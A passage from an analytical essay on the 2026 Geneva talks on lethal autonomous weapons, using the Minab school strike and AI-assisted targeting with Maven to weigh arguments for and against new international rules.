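Cuba wanted a wider definition that would cover semi-autonomous weapons, in which a person supervises the selection and engagement of targets. This would have come closer to covering a case like Minab, but it received little support that morning. Russia wanted to replace "target" with "manpower", to reflect the word "lethal" in the group's name.

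The dispute over Box III was about "human control", which the United States proposed replacing with "good faith human judgement and care" during the debate on the revised text. Many delegations replied that this was not enough to protect civilians or uphold the law. Good faith is about a person's intentions, so an officer who sincerely trusted the target record at Minab would have acted in good faith. Care is about effort. Neither requires that anyone be able to direct the weapon or stop it.

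Opponents of "human control" argued that the term does not appear in existing humanitarian law. The United States had similarly objected to "human operator" on Monday, saying that no instrument of humanitarian law uses it. Pakistan answered that states should judge a safeguard by whether it can meet the challenges of this century, not by whether the words are already in a treaty. On Friday morning the ICRC said the text should not only restate existing rules but also clarify how they apply to autonomous weapons and add specific measures for the problems such weapons raise.

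These replies do not fully answer the American objection, because a government can agree that autonomous weapons need new safeguards and still think "control" is too vague to put into law. But the phrase the United States proposed is no more precise than "control".

While delegates argued about wording, support for negotiating a treaty grew. In November 2025 Brazil had circulated a joint statement, drafted with Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, that called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. Forty-two CCW members had signed it. Varella reports that more than 70 states supported negotiations by the end of the March session, after a group of African states and others joined. That is over half of the CCW's 128 members.

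The mood on Friday afternoon was fairly good, according to the United Nations' transcript of the closing meeting. Austria spoke of a breakthrough that morning on one key issue and half a breakthrough on another earlier in the week. Pakistan's delegate was more wary, recalling that at the 2023 session tired delegates had sat until one or two in the morning and deleted almost everything of substance from the report. Belgium suggested presenting the text without requiring every delegation to endorse every word.

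### Who mentioned the school

None of the first 30 delegations to speak on the definition on Monday mentioned the school or the war in Iran. On Friday, Belgium said that "as we speak, people are being attacked by AI-driven autonomous systems", but it did not name a country or an attack.

On Wednesday a young member of Stop Killer Robots spoke on the floor about algorithmic bias and the need for users to understand a weapon's effects. Her account of the week, *Talking to the Future* (Barnard, 2026), describes automation bias as one of her main concerns but does not mention Minab.

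Varella's report, published on 11 March, comes closer to mentioning the strike. Varella bases an argument on the American use of Claude in the war on Iran and quotes a statement that innocent people in Iran and Gaza are already suffering from "AI-enabled digital dehumanisation". The report doesn't name the school either. This omission is notable because newspapers around the world had covered the strike by then, but its cause was still unclear, and Varella may have preferred examples in which AI's role was better established.

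Peter Asaro of Stop Killer Robots drew the clearest link to the strike that week, telling AFP outside the meeting on Wednesday that he was worried an AI system had misjudged the school. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026), a Reuters article about the conference published on 3 March, reported mounting concern over AI-assisted weapons but did not mention the school.

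So people made the connection mostly outside the meetings. Neither Varella nor Barnard reports anyone making it there, and a long speech on the subject would probably have attracted attention. Someone may still have mentioned it briefly during the five days, and Iran, which was on Monday's list of speakers after Norway, had the most reason to do so.

Other UN bodies in Geneva discussed the strike openly. On 6 March, the last day of the session, YubaNet (2026) carried a statement by UN human rights experts calling the strike a grave assault on children and education. They said at least 165 schoolgirls had died, a figure that later counts contradicted.

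Three weeks later the Human Rights Council held an urgent debate about the school strike. Iran, China and Cuba had requested it, according to Dawn (2026). The United Nations (2026) transcript shows that the Council approved the request on 25 March and met on 27 March, with 90 seconds for each speaker. The debate's title described the attack as a grave breach of humanitarian and human rights law and did not mention AI. Iran's foreign minister, Araghchi (2026), opened by condemning what he called an illegal war by two nuclear-armed states.

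Iran had good reason to choose the Human Rights Council, which can discuss a particular attack and say who was responsible, whereas the GGE was drafting general rules for a category of weapon. Iran could also accuse the United States of bombing a school without proving anything about software.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Campaigners in Geneva had a more convenient American example in the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic, in the weeks before the session, to change the terms on which the US military could use Claude. Anthropic prohibited its use for mass surveillance of people inside the United States and for fully autonomous weapons operating without human oversight.

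Varella quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Amodei added that the oversight needed to protect civilians and soldiers did not yet exist. He was therefore objecting to the technology as it stood, and his objection could weaken if the models became reliable enough. Many supporters of a treaty, however, object to letting a machine decide to kill at all.

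When Anthropic refused to give way, the government designated it a "supply chain risk", a label usually meant for suppliers that could expose military systems to an adversary. A few hours later, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. Under the reported wording, the military would not use OpenAI's system to independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

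The strength of that promise depends on what law and policy require. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and in Geneva the US delegation was trying to keep the words "human control" out of the rolling text. If no law or policy explicitly requires human control, the clause may restrict very little. A court or a contracting officer could read it more broadly, since human judgement over a weapon may be a form of control.

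Varella concluded that the dispute helped explain why the US delegation would not accept "human control". That is plausible as background but not as a cause, because the Pentagon had preferred "judgment" for years. She also concluded that states need binding rules because a company's terms of use are a poor substitute. She cited an article in which Jessica Dorsey, Elke Schwarz and three other academics argued that companies cannot be the last check on unreasonable government demands. The events support her second conclusion better, since a government that dislikes one supplier's limits can turn to another within hours.

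The dispute had less to do with Minab than its timing suggests. The US military kept using Claude in the war on Iran, reportedly until it could phase the model out. But it reportedly used Claude for intelligence work and targeting, while people decided whether to attack. Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons did not cover those uses, so even full compliance would not have ruled out using Claude in the Minab strike.

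### The September session

When the GGE met again on 31 August, the commentary in Asia Times cited the drone attack in Zaporizhzhia, a more recent example than the school strike. Burkhalter (2026) notes in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* that the UN and the ICRC could not confirm at a press conference in August that anyone had used a fully autonomous weapon.

The session ended on 4 September with an agreed definition and some basic principles, which the mandate had asked for. The result also met in den Bosch's own standard. He had said in March that he would consider it a personal failure if the group could report only that it had held good discussions.

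Others thought the concessions were too great. On 26 September The Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the negotiations and documents it had seen, reported that American and Russian representatives had removed several safeguards from the draft. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) summarises the story and says the deleted provisions concerned ethics and oversight. This fits Human Rights Watch's observation that the final version no longer mentions explainability or traceability. Løvold called the result heavily watered down.

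Pakistan had feared in March that the group would lose almost everything in a last-minute round of deletions. The group kept more than that, including the definition, and states that wanted a treaty could propose to build on it.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama submitted a plan to negotiate a new protocol in 2027, over three sessions totalling 25 days. According to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026), the proposal contained no specific prohibitions but would have used the September text as a starting point.

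On 23 October, Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee at the Review Conference, proposed a slower version, with 15 days of talks in 2027 and 15 more in 2028 to produce a draft protocol. Six days later, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution, which Løvold (2026) cited in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* as evidence of broad support for international controls. Such votes have limited value as a forecast, because a country can vote for controls without committing to any particular rule.

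When the conference opened on 16 November, Russia disputed the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations, including the European Union, speak. Løvold (2026) had reported the day before, in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, that Russia was expected to do this. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes how the dispute disrupted the opening day. In March Russia had let the session proceed after stating its conditions for NGOs, but this time it blocked the agenda.

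A clear majority still backed Schialer's proposal early in the week. The main source for what happened to its wording afterwards is Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns on the issue.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The main parts in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed; "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
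| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol"; then the same without the presumption |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

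By two in the morning, the states that wanted a treaty had already given up their most important demand, that the result be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates in the corridors said the head of its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. This is only a rumor, but it would explain why so many concessions made no difference.

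Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of The Guardian's report, says the attempt to agree on a treaty mandate failed just before five. Separately, some countries that are not members of the convention were angry that the conference had excluded several of them from the negotiations, and on the last day the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair.

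The final decision asks states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. They have until 2028, according to the Associated Press story *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains that the regulations they propose could be legally binding or optional. States could therefore write a protocol under this mandate, but any one of them can block it.

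Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty. Negotiators told NPR that it was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still function. That modest claim is probably fair. The previous mandate was to formulate elements "without prejudging" the nature of an instrument, while the new one is at least for the instrument itself.

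### Where governments stood

| Government | March 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Opposed new binding rules; wanted a definition centred on weapons that attack people | Refused to accept "negotiate" |
| United States | Opposed new binding rules; proposed "good faith human judgement and care" | Proposed five years to draft non-binding guidelines |
| Israel | Wanted a narrower definition based on what a weapon's designers intended | Indicated that it would oppose binding rules |
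| China | Wanted lethality in the definition and long-standing conventional weapons outside it | Supported a new protocol or was willing to accept one |
| Iran | Requested the Human Rights Council debate on Minab | Supported a new protocol or was willing to accept one |
| Ukraine | – | Supported a new protocol or was willing to accept one |
| The seven (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama) | Considered the rolling text a good basis for an instrument | Wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year |

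The November positions of China, Iran and Ukraine come from The Guardian, as cited by Bot Mutiny, and "support or willingness" covers a wide range of views. China could accept a protocol with a narrow definition without giving up much, because most weapons would fall outside it. Ukraine's position is more surprising, because it relies heavily on drones with some autonomy and its former defence minister strongly supports more autonomy. But Ukraine is under attack from Russian drones and may also want rules that Russia would have to follow.

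Observers disagree about how to divide the blame between Russia and the United States. Løvold names both in his headline and thinks both got what they wanted. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately stalled, while the Americans had sought a statement everyone could accept. Both accounts can be true, since Russia rejected the last compromise and the United States had spent the year trying to weaken the text. NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported the American five-year plan on the opening day. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch dismissed that timetable, telling The Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

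The position of some European governments is also less clear than either camp suggests. NPR lists France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. The Guardian lists both, along with the UK, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, among the countries that resisted a binding law. One explanation is that France and Germany were willing to negotiate a protocol but not to promise in advance that it would bind them. In March, France had said it hoped the rolling text would lead to negotiations within the CCW, which is consistent with either account.

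### Whether Minab changed any government's position

No public evidence shows that the strike changed any country's position at the talks. All seven leaders of the push for a treaty had praised the rolling text by the end of the March session, and Brazil and Ireland had helped draft the joint statement more than three months before the strike. Russia and the United States opposed binding rules on 3 March, when nobody had established who hit the school, and still opposed them in November, after the UN mission had published its findings.

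If the strike affected the talks, it most likely did so through the growth from 42 to more than 70 states during the March session, which happened within a week of the strike. But a group of African states accounted for part of that growth, and such groups usually need time to agree on a common position. The approaching Review Conference also gave them a reason to declare their position that spring, regardless of the strike. Stronger evidence for Minab's influence would be at least one government that mentioned the strike when it joined. Varella doesn't mention any, though such a statement would have been well worth reporting.

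In March, China and Iran asked the Human Rights Council to discuss the school strike, and in November both were open to a protocol. The strike may have made that position more attractive to Iran, which could present itself as a victim of AI-assisted war. However, this would be a change only if Iran had previously held a different view, and neither country is known to have cited Minab as its reason.

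Bloomberg published an account of the Pentagon review two months before the Review Conference, claiming that staff had relied too much on Maven. This could have revived the subject, but when NPR explained the issue on 16 November, its examples of AI-assisted weapons came from Ukraine and Gaza. The Guardian mentioned the 1,000 targets that US forces hit on the first day of the war in Iran as background to the talks. After the conference, Nicole van Rooijen, the head of Stop Killer Robots, spoke of "AI in the targeting cycle", which would cover Maven, but the mandate that states had just adopted was for autonomous weapons.

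In den Bosch had told Le Poidevin in early March that states would realistically miss the UN secretary-general's 2026 deadline for a binding agreement. He said they were struggling to reach consensus even on non-binding elements, and warned that without an agreement some countries might pursue a treaty elsewhere.

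## Arguments drawn from the strike for and against new rules

No public evidence shows that the Minab strike changed any government's position, but people outside the talks kept citing it in their arguments. Few of them set out their reasoning as numbered premises, so any such list is a reconstruction. The two sides also overlap. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but it also supplies some of the best evidence that the strike broke existing law, which opponents of a treaty could use.

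### Fast targeting weakens human checking

Five weeks after the strike, Hehir (2026) argued in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that the war showed the need for binding rules. Anna Hehir works on military AI at the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned for such rules.

1. AI-assisted targeting produces targets faster than people can check them.

Peter Asaro of Stop Killer Robots raised the same worry with AFP (2026) in the first week of the war, asking how far people review the targets on such lists. One objection is that an army can produce a list quickly without attacking at the same speed, because it can hire more reviewers or hold targets back. Campaigners can reply that armies buy the software for its speed. The British army has tried out a prototype called ASGARD that is supposed to cut the time from finding a target to hitting it from hours or days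 to minutes.

2. Minab shows what this costs.

One objection to this premise is that the false label was older than the software. Hehir grants that most accounts blame human error, and says only that the strike shows the danger of acting quickly on faulty intelligence. In Opinio Juris, Taylor Woodcock and Jessica Dorsey go further, arguing that AI could have made the mistake worse even if it didn't create it, because the software turns old data into attacks at great speed and its interface hides where the data came from. Just Security suggested in March that software might have "laundered" the old label, making it look like the result of a fresh analysis.

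3. Autonomous weapons weaken checking further, because nobody approves the particular target.

Losing the approval step would still matter even though it failed at Minab, because a reviewer with one recent picture could have stopped the strike. When a weapon picks its target after launch, nobody is in a position to look at a picture of that target.

4. States therefore need binding rules that keep people in control.

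The objection is that control alone doesn't make people check anything. Hehir's proposal partly addresses this, because she also wants legal review before an army uses a system, proof that the system is reliable, and limits on where and when it may operate.

If the Pentagon's report showed that AI had no causal part in the strike, which Bloomberg's September account makes unlikely, Minab would be a case like Belgrade in 1999, where people failed to check a target and software did not contribute to the failure. Campaigners would then need other cases, such as Lavender, to support the claim that AI weakens checking. They could still argue that human checks fail often enough that a weapon without one would be dangerous, but they would have to admit that removing the software would not by itself restore the checks.

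Even if AI did contribute, the argument combines two effects that need different remedies. In an invented example, an army reviews 100 targets by hand, 1 per cent of its records are wrong, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the wrong ones. On average, 0.2 wrong targets get through. With software, the army reviews 1,000 targets and hurried reviewers catch only 60 per cent of the wrong ones, so four get through, 20 times as many. The larger number of targets accounts for a factor of ten, and the weaker checking for a factor of two. A rule that restored the quality of each review would still let two wrong targets through, ten times as many as without the software.

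The pace of the bombing is uncertain. For the first four days, Völkerrechtsblog gives nearly 2,000 targets, Hehir 4,000, and Woodcock and Dorsey about 5,000. Woodcock and Dorsey attribute 2,000 of theirs to Grok, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI that the Pentagon has added to Maven, although earlier reports credited Claude with the first day's targets. None of these figures includes the number of mistakes. Without error rates for attacks made with and without the software, nobody can show how much it weakens checking, though the amount of work it adds is easy to see.

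### Nobody answers for a decision that software has shaped

Lawyers and campaigners often make this argument about accountability together with the one about speed. The accountability argument doesn't depend on whether AI makes more mistakes than people do.

1. To hold someone responsible for an attack, investigators have to establish what that person knew and decided.

Almost nobody disputes that responsibility cannot pass to machines. Stop Killer Robots told delegates in March that it welcomed a sentence in the rolling text saying so, and Just Security likewise insists that a person must answer for the approval. But that sentence establishes only that some human is responsible, and a prosecutor still has to find out which one.

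2. Targeting software makes this harder to establish.

Woodcock and Dorsey argue that information now passes through so many people and programs that investigators will struggle to trace what anyone had available or ignored. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for a UN meeting in June, lists several ways this can happen. Nobody may be able to read the model's reasoning, for instance, or the user may not know what data went into it. The reasons can also be institutional, such as classification and trade secrets.

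In an interview with the Asser Institute, Marta Bo proposes better record-keeping, including audit trails that use blockchain technology, which makes it hard to alter an entry later without detection. An earlier case suggests that this would be an improvement. On the night of 2–3 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, CENTCOM's chief technology officer said that month that machine-learning algorithms from Project Maven had helped to identify the targets. But Hehir writes that when people asked about civilian deaths in reported AI-assisted strikes in Iraq that year, apparently the same ones, the department answered that it could not determine whether it had used AI. The department either had no usable log or did not consult the one it had, and a better log would solve only the first problem.

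3. Without new rules, the people responsible will therefore escape.

People escaped punishment for strikes before the software existed, which weakens the claim that the software is what lets them escape. Nobody faced criminal charges for the 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz. The leaked accounts of the Minab strike describe human decisions that the Pentagon could trace, above all the decision to bypass the warnings about old intelligence. Outsiders cannot name the officers because the Pentagon has not published its findings. A campaigner could reply that secrecy and opaque software reinforce each other, because an army that doesn't want to explain a strike can say it doesn't know what the program did.

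The Minab strike therefore better supports a narrower rule, one requiring armies to record what a system recommended and who accepted it, and to show those records to an independent investigator. It is a poor example of software making it hard to tell who was responsible.

### The technology is already in use, so delay is costly

Advocates of new rules can point to the war in Iran for an example of AI-assisted targeting and to the war in Ukraine for drones that can finish an attack by themselves. Citing both makes a future problem seem current.

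1. Armies already use both technologies.

Iran and Ukraine involve different technologies. The evidence from Iran concerns software that helps people choose targets, while most of the drones in Ukraine attack something a pilot has chosen. Reports of drones that choose their own targets are few and mostly unconfirmed. Hehir connects the two technologies with a scenario in which a language model adds false information to an intelligence assessment, someone approves the resulting target in seconds, and a swarm of autonomous drones attacks it. Each step is technically conceivable, but no public report describes all of them happening together.

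2. What armies do in these wars will become normal.

The Diplomatic Insight's *How ‘Epic Fury’ Exposed International Humanitarian Law’s Fatal Gap*, which takes its title from the American name for the campaign against Iran, called the November Review Conference the last scheduled opportunity to act before such methods became the "baseline" for the next conflict. There is some evidence for this prediction, since in March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its long-term funding. But the use of a weapon can also lead states to ban it. Armies had used anti-personnel mines for decades before most states banned them, and the injuries from mines were a large part of the argument for the ban.

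3. Each year of delay therefore makes an agreement harder to reach or less effective.

Sceptics can answer that an early treaty is no use if the main military powers stay outside it. The Diplomatic Insight says a ban without the states that deploy such systems "produces no protection". That is too strong, because a treaty would still bind the countries that joined and might put pressure on companies and allies of those that did not. Hehir counts 130 governments that support a legally binding instrument. Still, neither of the countries that fired on Iran is likely to join early, so people in Iran would have gained little from a treaty.

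The argument is a reason to hurry, but it offers little guidance on what states should agree on. The conference was the last scheduled opportunity, and it ended with states promising only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. If Hehir and others are right about the pace, two more years of talks matter a great deal. But a quick agreement would not help much if its definition left out Maven and most drones in Ukraine, the examples that made the matter seem urgent.

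### Decision-support systems need rules of their own

Some campaigners instead concluded from the limits of the Geneva talks that, if Maven is not a weapon, states should regulate it as something else.

Human Rights Watch's June briefing contains the most detailed proposal. It calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions", and for openness about what AI already does. The organisation was joining a call by Stop Killer Robots, which it helped to found. The moratorium would last until states had taken steps to ensure that:

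- systems that contribute to the use of force don't rely on unreliable data or on data that someone gathered unlawfully;
- people keep meaningful control, at a speed and scale that users can cope with mentally;
- decisions about life and death are not automated in practice, even if a person formally makes them;
- the systems are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

*Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), which Amnesty International published on 16 June, is broader. JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* reports more than 200 signatories, including groups and individual advocates. The signatories want states to halt the use of AI tools in military targeting and to stop exporting decision-support systems for it. They also want companies to refuse contracts with armed forces that may be violating international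 law.

Both proposals rest on similar premises.

1. Software that proposes or ranks targets can influence an attack as much as a weapon does.

Admiral Cooper, who commanded the US campaign, gave the standard answer in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (Chatham House, *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare*, 2026). The signatories reply that approval can become a rubber stamp. Both can be right, since Cooper was describing who has the authority and the signatories are worried about how people use it.

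2. Having a person approve each target is not a sufficient safeguard.

The signatories reject the idea that a "human in the loop" or any other technical or procedural fix can work at present, whereas Human Rights Watch sets conditions for ending the moratorium, which implies that some combination of fixes could eventually be enough. The signatories' claim is hard to reconcile with Minab, where a procedural fix, holding back unchecked records for a few days, might well have saved the school. Their position is more convincing for judgements that images cannot settle, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

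3. States should therefore stop using these systems until they have better rules.

The moratorium's effect at Minab would have depended on how the words "as the basis for" were read. The false label came from a database and apparently led Maven to recommend the site. On a narrow reading, the database was the basis of the decision, so the moratorium would not have applied. On a broad reading, no officer could have used Maven's list, but officers could still have found the compound in the database. They would probably have attacked fewer places on the first day, and the school might or might not have been among them.

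Another drawback of a complete halt, which its supporters rarely discuss, is that it would cover software that compares satellite pictures to check whether a military building has become a civilian one. The moratorium could allow such a tool if states agreed that a program that only removes targets from a list is not the basis for attacking them. The joint statement's wording would make this exception harder to make.

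The proposals reached governments at a UN meeting in Geneva on 15–17 June, which the General Assembly had requested the previous December. It was the first UN gathering specifically on AI in the military domain, and it was separate from the talks on autonomous weapons. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants discussed Maven's use in Iran along with other systems. They considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, but agreed on none. Russia firmly opposed anything binding, and the United States did not attend. Most of those present thought more consultations would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that states prepare follow-up steps for the General Assembly to discuss in the autumn.

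Chatham House had written in March that a binding international framework was unlikely in the short term, and the June meeting bore this out. It proposed instead that armed forces write their own rules. It thought this would be in their interest, because rules could keep them from relying too much on AI-supported targeting and so reduce mistaken strikes. That may be true in general, but the officers who bypassed the warnings at Minab, reportedly to save time, worked for an army that had rules.

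Brian Hudson made a more specific national proposal in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article for Foreign Policy In Focus. After an attack that gravely harmed civilians, the Pentagon would have to pause, let an independent auditor examine the attack and account for it in public. The rule would not have saved the school, because it takes effect only after a disaster, but it could have protected other places. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, and most of those came after 28 February. Commanders would object that an enemy could use the pause to recover. Limiting the pause to fixed targets with old records would address much of that objection, and Congress could impose it without waiting for Russia.

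### The law exists and nobody enforces it

The strike very probably violated rules that already bind the United States. Most campaigners accept this, and the first argument against new rules starts from it.

1. Existing law already required US forces to verify the target.

Lawyers on both sides agree on this, but they differ over what "feasible" requires. Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot use time pressure as an excuse if it created that pressure by choosing a fast method. This is a sensible reading of the duty, but no treaty states it in those words. A new rule could settle the question, which would be useful even if, on Human Rights Watch's reading, it only restated existing law.

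2. That duty also covers attacks prepared with AI.

Natali Gbele argues in Völkerrechtsblog that the existing duty to check the target implies a duty to check the software. She also thinks "human error" is too narrow a description of Minab, since people make the final decision using information that other people and programs have already sorted.

The law may fall short, according to Hehir, because commanders weigh civilian harm against military advantage one strike at a time. If each of 1,000 strikes in a day lawfully killed ten civilians, 10,000 people would be dead and no single attack would have broken the rule. This gap is real, but militaries could exploit it in large bombing campaigns even before AI. It also has little to do with Minab, where the building was the wrong target. The rolling text would not close the gap either, because it limits the number of attacks by a weapon but not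 the number of civilian deaths in a campaign.

3. The United States has not enforced the law in this case.

On 12 March, Human Rights Watch (2026) called for reform and accountability within the US military. In late June, Amnesty International USA complained in *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) that the public was no closer to answers. The investigating general had already submitted his findings in April, which weakens the possible defense that a careful inquiry takes time.

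4. So states should enforce the law they have instead of writing more.

This last step doesn't follow from the others. A state can do both, and precise rules are often easier to enforce than general ones. An investigator can quickly tell whether an army broke a rule that no target record may be more than a year old, while lawyers can argue for years about whether a check was feasible. In March, Stop Killer Robots asked delegates to delete the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations" from the introduction to Box IV of the rolling text. The phrase implied that the box's measures went beyond what the law required, and the campaign wanted to make them part of the law.

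Sceptics reasonably reply that a government that keeps its own investigation secret under the present rules might do the same under new ones, or not sign them. New rules would need inspections, mandatory disclosure or some other means of enforcement. The seven countries that proposed treaty negotiations in October included no specific prohibitions in their plan and no provision for inspectors.

Almost no one who wrote about the legality of the Minab strike went on to argue that enforcing existing law is enough and new rules are unnecessary. Just Security called for a public investigation but did not argue against new rules. The argument suits the United States, which proposed non-binding guidelines in November, but it is awkward for an American official to make while the findings on Minab remain unpublished.

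### A treaty on autonomous weapons would have missed the strike

This argument is the simplest, and most of the evidence for it comes from the definition that states discussed in Geneva. No government seems to have publicly made the argument about Minab, though the American and Israeli proposals in March would have had this effect.

| Premise | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| The Geneva talks cover only weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. | States could widen the definition, as Cuba wanted. | Cuba's proposal got little support, and the chair's September explanation excludes targets that people have chosen. |
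| People chose the school building as a target. | The Pentagon has not published the approval, so this depends on leaks. | No leak describes software ordering the attack, and CNN's sources said a senior officer had to approve each target. |
| A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore not have prevented the strike. | Its rules on training and automation bias might have improved the use of Maven too. | That is possible, but the treaty would not have required it. |
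| A strike that the treaty would not have prevented gives no reason to adopt it. | Minab shows what can happen when checking fails, and an autonomous weapon removes a check. | The same lesson supports better databases and slower approvals at least as well. |

The first three premises are sound. Human Rights Watch effectively accepts them, since it leaves autonomous weapons out of its June briefing and treats them as a separate problem that needs its own treaty. It would be a mistake to claim that the treaty under discussion in Geneva would have saved the children killed in Minab.

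The last premise is weaker. A law against drunk driving would not prevent a crash caused by bad brakes, but the crash might still be evidence of how little time drivers have to react. Similarly, Minab can be evidence about human checking even if the treaty does not cover it. How much weight it deserves depends on how similar the checking of targets at CENTCOM is to the checking required before launching an autonomous weapon. An officer at CENTCOM could have found the error by looking at one building, but someone who launches a weapon like the Harpy has to judge in advance everything it might attack. That task is harder, and Minab provides little evidence about it.

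If opponents say that Minab is irrelevant because a person made the decision, they concede that the decisive failure was in a system no one is negotiating about. That concession strengthens the case for separate rules on decision support.

### More automation could have caught the mistake

Albergotti argued against blaming AI for the strike by comparing military AI with self-driving cars. He says self-driving cars have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, yet a single accident can end a whole programme. Others might reasonably infer that strict limits on AI could lead to more civilian deaths.

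1. The information that would have saved the school was available.

   This premise is well supported. Satellite pictures showed the new walls, and a search of public sources would have turned up a school.

2. Software can compare pictures and search public records faster than people can.

That is also true, but somebody has to give it the right pictures and decide which changes matter. A new wall may mean that a school has moved in or that a base has improved its security.

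3. More automation would therefore reduce mistakes.

The comparison with cars is weak here because car makers and regulators can count crashes per mile, whereas no one has published the number of wrong targets per thousand strikes, with or without AI. Albergotti himself points out that automation increases the number of possible strikes, so it could produce deadly errors on a large scale even if each strike were safer. If software halved the error rate and an army attacked ten times as many targets, the army would hit five times as many wrong ones.

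4. States should be wary of rules that restrict it.

A ban on software that proposes targets would still allow people to use software to look for schools, but a general halt to AI in targeting would not.

CENTCOM is now testing this argument in practice. According to The Yeshiva World, which summarised a Bloomberg report in September, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software after the strike. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. CENTCOM has also added more public information about civilian activity near possible targets and strengthened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

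These changes are sensible and address the particular mistake at Minab. The public information matters most because it doesn't come from the database that was wrong. If Maven checked its recommendations only against the records it had used to make them, it would probably confirm them.

But the upgraded software still cannot correct the military's official databases. If it detects that a naval building has become a school, a person has to enter the correction, and the next planner who works from the official record may still see the old label. According to The New Arab, an earlier finding about the Minab site also failed to reach the official databases.

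Officers may also treat the absence of a warning as proof that a target is safe to strike. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, told Albergotti that there was a risk of relying too much on machines and "short-circuiting critical human review". Suppose that reviewers working alone would find five of ten wrong records, but stop looking once they have the new tool. The tool must then find at least six for civilians to be better off. Good software might do that, but The Yeshiva World's account contains no figure for how many errors the new version catches, and some officials and experts it mentions still worry about old intelligence.

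The larger difficulty is that an alert from the software may not stop a strike. At Minab, neither the analyst's 2019 note nor the automatic warnings did, and another alert could have failed too.

A software warning might do better if it were more specific. If software checked 1,000 target records, ten of them wrong, and flagged nine of the wrong ones but also mistakenly flagged 5 per cent of the other 990, it would produce about 59 alerts. At an hour each, five people could review them in one 12-hour day. A warning that the intelligence is old might apply to hundreds of records at once and doesn't indicate what could be inside a particular building, so it is much easier to dismiss than a warning that the building may now be a school.

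A commander under pressure to produce targets could still dismiss an alert. It is unclear from the reported changes whether an unresolved alert now stops a strike or only appears on the screen. An automatic hold would be a stronger safeguard, particularly if only someone outside the operation could lift it and had to record a reason. It would slow some attacks on real military sites, and commanders would want an exception for targets that might move or fire. That exception would not have covered a naval compound that had been in the files for decades.
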